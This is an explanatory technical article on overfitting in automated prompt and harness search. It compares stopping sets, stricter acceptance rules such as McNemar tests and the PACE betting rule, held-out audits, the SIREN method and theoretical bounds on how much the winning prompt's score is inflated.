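*GEPA is Better Than You Think* suggests using a fourth set of examples, the stopping set, to choose which prompt to return. Whenever a prompt takes the lead on the selection set, the program also scores it on the stopping set. These scores don't affect which prompts become parents. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the best stopping score, or the earliest one if there is a tie. Because only the leaders are scored on the stopping set, far fewer prompts have a chance to win by luck.

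The post's author used this design in the AIME experiment with GPT-5-mini, with 45 problems for feedback, 45 for selection and 30 for stopping. Over five attempts at the 2026 contest, the prompt chosen using the stopping set solved an average of 23.4 of the 30 problems, compared with 22.2 for the one chosen using the selection set. The author then ran a new search with the 30 stopping problems added to the selection set. Three prompts tied for the lead, and the author tested two of them, which solved 21.0 and 21.4 problems, compared with 21.0 for the seed prompt.

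This is weak evidence because it comes from only one search with each design. A tie-break between two prompts on the stopping set also helped. In a single pass through the test, the chosen prompt solved 26 problems and the other solved 23.

The winning prompt's score on the tasks used to decide when to stop is also biased upward. If seven prompts all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best score on 30 tasks would be about 11 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. An unbiased final score requires a separate set of tasks that was not used to make any choice.

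*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) shows what can happen without a final check on held-out data. The study searched for prompts for models that look for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. Searches showed gains of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept prompts, but these gains were not confirmed on 47 held-out consultations. The researchers released the first search's prompt before checking it on the held-out set, and it then had a false-alarm rate of 21.9% on new data. For a later search, they measured the starting prompts on the held-out set in advance and planned to release the winner only if it did better in a single test there. It did not, so they released nothing.

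Splitting the data into search, validation and test sets can't expose a flaw that all three share. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied evolved agent harnesses in 16 settings and found that choosing the final harness on a validation set didn't reliably prevent overfitting. In one case, all three sets contained the same artefact, so a higher test score didn't necessarily mean better mathematical reasoning. On ALFWorld, the harnesses scored almost perfectly even on task types withheld from the search, which the study attributes to a stronger proposer passing on knowledge specific to the benchmark.

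Test tasks from a different source give a better check. *VERSE* (2026) evolves coding harnesses on Python projects and includes a test on 107 newer tasks, 87 of them in other programming languages. Even a random split needs checking for duplicates. Hu and Tang found that 12 questions in their held-out set also appeared word for word among the remaining TREC tasks, although removing them didn't change the conclusions.

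The rule for stopping the search also matters. A common one in machine learning is to stop once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of rounds. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) argues that a search also needs a way to choose which earlier version to return, and makes both decisions from repeated comparisons on the same validation tasks.

### More selection tasks or more search?

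Using more selection tasks makes comparisons between prompts more reliable, but it reduces the number of prompts a search can test. With a budget of $B$ rollouts and $n$ tasks, a search can fully test at most $B/n$ prompts. For example, 1,000 rollouts are enough to test 62 prompts on 16 tasks but only three on 256.

Hu and Tang's runs of GEPA on TREC show how this works out at 1,000 rollouts:

| Selection tasks | Rewrites attempted | Measured gain | Real gain | Lead of the best prompt over the returned one |
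|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 40 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 4.9 |
| 64 | About 15 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 2.1 |
| 256 | About 4 | 15.9 | 18.9 | 0.2 |

The last column compares prompts by their held-out accuracy. With 16 tasks, the search wrote at least one prompt that scored about five points higher than the one it returned, but it could not identify that prompt from its selection scores. Luck on the held-out tasks probably inflates this gap, but Hu and Tang scored only about a quarter of the prompts in those runs and may have missed even better ones.

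A developer could therefore search with a small set and then rescore the best candidates on new tasks. Testing ten candidates on 100 tasks each would take another 1,000 rollouts. Hu and Tang didn't try this, so it's unclear whether a longer search would be a better use of those rollouts.

Adding selection tasks is a better use of rollouts when the number of candidates is fixed, as it was for MIPROv2. Hu and Tang's own searches also gained more on TREC with 256 tasks than with 16, but the 256-task searches ran for the same number of generations and so needed 16 times as many rollouts.

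### Stricter rules for accepting a prompt

Under greedy acceptance, a new prompt replaces the current one if it scores higher by any amount. The simplest stricter rule is to require a minimum improvement. Ma and colleagues, for example, accept a new harness only if it correctly answers more validation questions than the current one by more than a set number.

A significance test takes the noise into account. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one prompt solves and the other doesn't. If the prompts are equally good, each such task is equally likely to favour either one. In the study of clinical notes, a prompt that seemed to gain 5.2 points solved eight tasks that the other prompt failed, and failed three that the other solved. Eleven coin flips give a split at least that uneven 23% of the time, so this was weak evidence of an improvement.

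An ordinary test fixes the number of tasks in advance. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a betting game that can stop early. The program starts with a wealth $W$ of 1 and bets half of it on the new prompt at every disagreement:

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1.5\,W & \text{if only the new prompt solves the task} \\ 0.5\,W & \text{if only the current prompt solves it.} \end{cases}$$

The program accepts the new prompt as soon as its stake $W$, which starts at 1, reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that $W$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Each win multiplies $W$ by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight wins in a row are therefore enough, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, but after one early loss it takes ten wins. Eight wins and three losses leave $W$ at only 3.2, although the program would already have accepted the prompt if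 all eight wins had come first.

This 5% limit applies to each new prompt separately, so a search that tests 100 useless prompts could still accept about five. Hu and Tang note that the guarantee no longer holds if the program first picks the best of several rewrites or reuses the same tasks in later generations.

Two other rules work differently. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. A Bayesian threshold uses a pilot search to learn what rewrites are usually like. Suppose rewrites change true accuracy by $\mu$ on average, with a spread of $s$, and each measured gain has an independent error of $e$. The expected true gain of a rewrite with a measured gain of $\hat{\Delta}$ is

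$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\hat{\Delta} - \mu),$$

which is positive only if $\hat{\Delta} > -\mu e^2 / s^2$. In Hu and Tang's pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B on TREC, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. If the error with 16 tasks is eight points, a rewrite has to gain about 12 points to be worth accepting. With 256 tasks the error would be two points and the threshold less than one. The pilot is expensive, though, because it scores every rewrite on a large set.

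#### Do these rules help?

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, with 40 selection tasks from GSM8K. In one experiment, the seed prompt contained an instruction that badly hurt performance and that the proposer could delete. With the 1.5B model, greedy acceptance accepted 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them did not improve performance on 120 fresh tasks. PACE accepted only the deletion. Both methods produced final prompts that scored about 57 points above the seed. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE.

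In another experiment, no real improvement was available and the solver sampled its answers at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them useless, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run, and accuracy stayed within about a point of the seed prompt's. But PACE can reject real improvements. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that deleting it would raise accuracy by about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

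Hu and Tang compared three other rules with greedy acceptance over complete searches, as part of their pre-registered study. These are the average held-out gains over eight runs with 16 selection tasks:

| Solver and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
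| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. Across all four settings, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below it and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test avoided harmful changes mostly by rejecting almost every change. It accepted one prompt in eight runs with the 7B model on TREC. No rule consistently beat greedy acceptance with 64 tasks either.

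The stricter rules did help with single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayesian decision raised it by 0.28. The Bayesian rule accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions and the greedy rule in 44%. About half of the rewrites the Bayesian rule accepted were still harmful, so most of its advantage came from accepting fewer.

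Hu and Tang suggest that lock-in causes the difference. In complete searches, the current prompt's lucky score already blocks many rewrites, so a stricter rule adds little protection and may reject more real improvements.

The two studies also tested different conditions. Shawn's main experiment had one enormous improvement to find, which is easy to detect with 40 tasks. On TREC, the first rewrites by the Qwen2.5 models gained only five to seven points on average, or about one task in 16. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, so it would almost never accept such a rewrite with 16 tasks. Hu and Tang tested PACE only on single decisions, where it gained an average of 0.02 points.

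Random variation in the answers may explain the rest. Hu and Tang's solver gave one fixed answer per prompt and task, so a prompt that scored well by luck kept its score. If Shawn's program sampled new answers from the current prompt in each round, a lucky prompt would have lost its high score and been easier to replace. Stricter rules for replacing prompts should be most useful when the solver's scores are noisy or every change to a prompt is costly. There is little evidence that they lead to better final prompts.

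### Checking a gain on fresh tasks

A developer who can't prevent inflation can still measure it. Hu and Tang took the current prompt after 19 generations and scored it and the seed on fresh audit tasks. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain, in percentage points:

| Source of the reported gain | Extra rollouts | Search with 16 selection tasks | Search with 64 | Search with 256 |
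|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 audit tasks | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 audit tasks | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 audit tasks | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For a search with 16 selection tasks, a 64-task audit cut the error from 15.5 points to 5.7 and removed an average bias of 10.8 points. The audit added 128 rollouts, a tenth of the 1,280 the search used to score its candidates. For a search with 256 selection tasks, the selection set gave a smaller error than the 64-task audit, although its estimate was still 1.8 points too high on average.

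An error of 5.7 points is still large compared with the true gain, which averaged only 6.2 points in the searches with 16 tasks. If the difference between two prompts' results has a variance of about 0.2 per task, the error with $m$ audit tasks is $\sqrt{0.2/m}$, so reducing it to two points takes about 500 tasks. The audit stays unbiased only if the developer doesn't use it to choose between prompts.

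Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no extra rollouts. At each step, it shrinks the winner's lead over the average candidate, and shrinks it more when less of the variation in scores seems real. With 16 selection tasks, this nearly removed the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. Luck already built up in the current prompt's score affects every candidate's measured gain equally, so comparing the candidates with each other can't reveal it.

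#### What SIREN adds

An audit tests one chosen prompt. SIREN, the method that Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, estimates how well a rule for choosing among the search's best prompts will do on new tasks. It works as follows:

1. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and sets aside a pool of tasks that the search didn't use.
2. The program splits the pool at random into two halves. Scores on one half determine a weight for each prompt, and the other half measures the weighted average accuracy.
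3. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results.
4. To obtain a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the tasks 2,000 times, without rerunning the search.

SIREN's main addition is a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about which prompt is best as well as noise in the final scores. The interval also lets a developer compare searches with different budgets. SIREN gives prompts weights that change smoothly with their scores, because always choosing the top prompt makes the interval unreliable when several prompts are nearly tied. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the top prompt was always chosen, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

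However, smooth weights change what the method measures. In the main experiments, a prompt that scored ten points higher than another received only about 11% more weight, so SIREN's estimate was close to the average accuracy of the shortlist. A developer who deploys only the best prompt may want that prompt's accuracy instead.

SIREN's estimates correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases when measured against its own reference score, compared with 109 for the winner's raw score. But when the researchers used fresh data to judge each method against the quantity it was meant to estimate, both were right in 165 cases, and their average errors were 0.24 and 0.22 points. Neither result accounts for luck in the search itself, because SIREN treats the shortlist as fixed.

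### How much can a search overfit in theory?

If the proposer never reads the selection tasks, a search can overfit them only through the results it acts on. Suppose the search makes $b$ comparisons, each with two possible outcomes. If the feedback set and all random choices are fixed, each sequence of outcomes leads to one final prompt, so the search can return at most $2^b$ different prompts.

For any one prompt fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a lucky score. With $n$ independent selection tasks, the probability that the score exceeds true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to any of the $2^b$ prompts is at most $2^b e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that equal to a small probability $d$ shows that, with probability at least $1-d$, the returned prompt's inflation is no more than

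$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

For 20 comparisons, 256 tasks and $d = 0.05$, the limit is 18 points. With only 16 tasks, it would be 73 points. For a single prompt written in advance and tested on 256 tasks, it would be 7.6 points.

Such limits are much higher than typical inflation because they cover the worst case. In each generation of Hu and Tang's searches, the program could accept one of four rewrites or none, so 20 generations of choices amount to about 46 bits. With 256 tasks, that gives a limit of 26 points, whereas average inflation was between 1 and 5 points.

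The argument fails if the proposer reads the selection tasks, because the list of possible prompts then depends on them. A proposer could copy all 256 answers into its first rewrite and get a perfect score without any comparisons, even if the prompt was useless on new tasks.

Giving the proposer scores weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. In *SPLICE*, the proposer receives its parent's validation score. A score on 256 right-or-wrong tasks has 257 possible values, or about eight bits of information. After 20 such scores, the limit rises to about 47 points. *VERSE* hides the content of its validation tasks but shows its proposer which of them each edit fixed or broke, which can reveal much more than a single score.

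Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, derived this kind of bound and tested its predictions. They evolved sets of 2 to 16 worked examples to place before every question, not written instructions. The program chose from about 1,000 examples and swapped them at random, so no proposer read any tasks. If it compares $\kappa$ prompts at a time for $b$ rounds, then

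$$P(\text{gap} > \varepsilon) \le 2\kappa^b e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where the gap can be in either direction. Random search writes all its prompts before seeing any score and makes one choice at the end, so $b$ replaces $\kappa^b$. With 500 tasks, 100 prompts and a 5% risk, the formula gives a limit of about 27 points for evolution with two prompts at a time and 9 for random search. With 16 times as many tasks, both limits fall to a quarter of that.

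The bound predicts that overfitting should increase with longer searches and decrease with larger task sets. These are test accuracies for LLaMA2-70B on GSM8K, with 12 worked examples chosen using one-sixteenth of the training set:

| Search method | 50 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| Portfolio | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Discrete (1+1) | 66.9 | 66.1 |
| Lengler | 67.7 | 66.0 |
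| Lengler with recombination | 65.5 | 65.4 |

All four evolutionary methods did slightly worse after the longer search, and random search did better. On the full training set, Videau and colleagues saw no overfitting up to 150 comparisons. Both results fit the predictions, but most of the declines are smaller than the GSM8K test's sampling error of about 1.3 points. Several published scores are also identical for different numbers of examples, so the results may contain fewer independent runs than they appear to.

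A small limit on the gap doesn't make a prompt good. In tests with eight examples on the reduced training set, random search reached 46.6% on the training tasks, compared with 51.7% for the best evolutionary method. Videau and colleagues suggest larger generations as a compromise. Testing 100 new prompts one at a time against the current one allows 100 bits of selection, while testing them in ten batches of ten allows only about 35. However, batching gives the search only ten chances to build on an earlier improvement.
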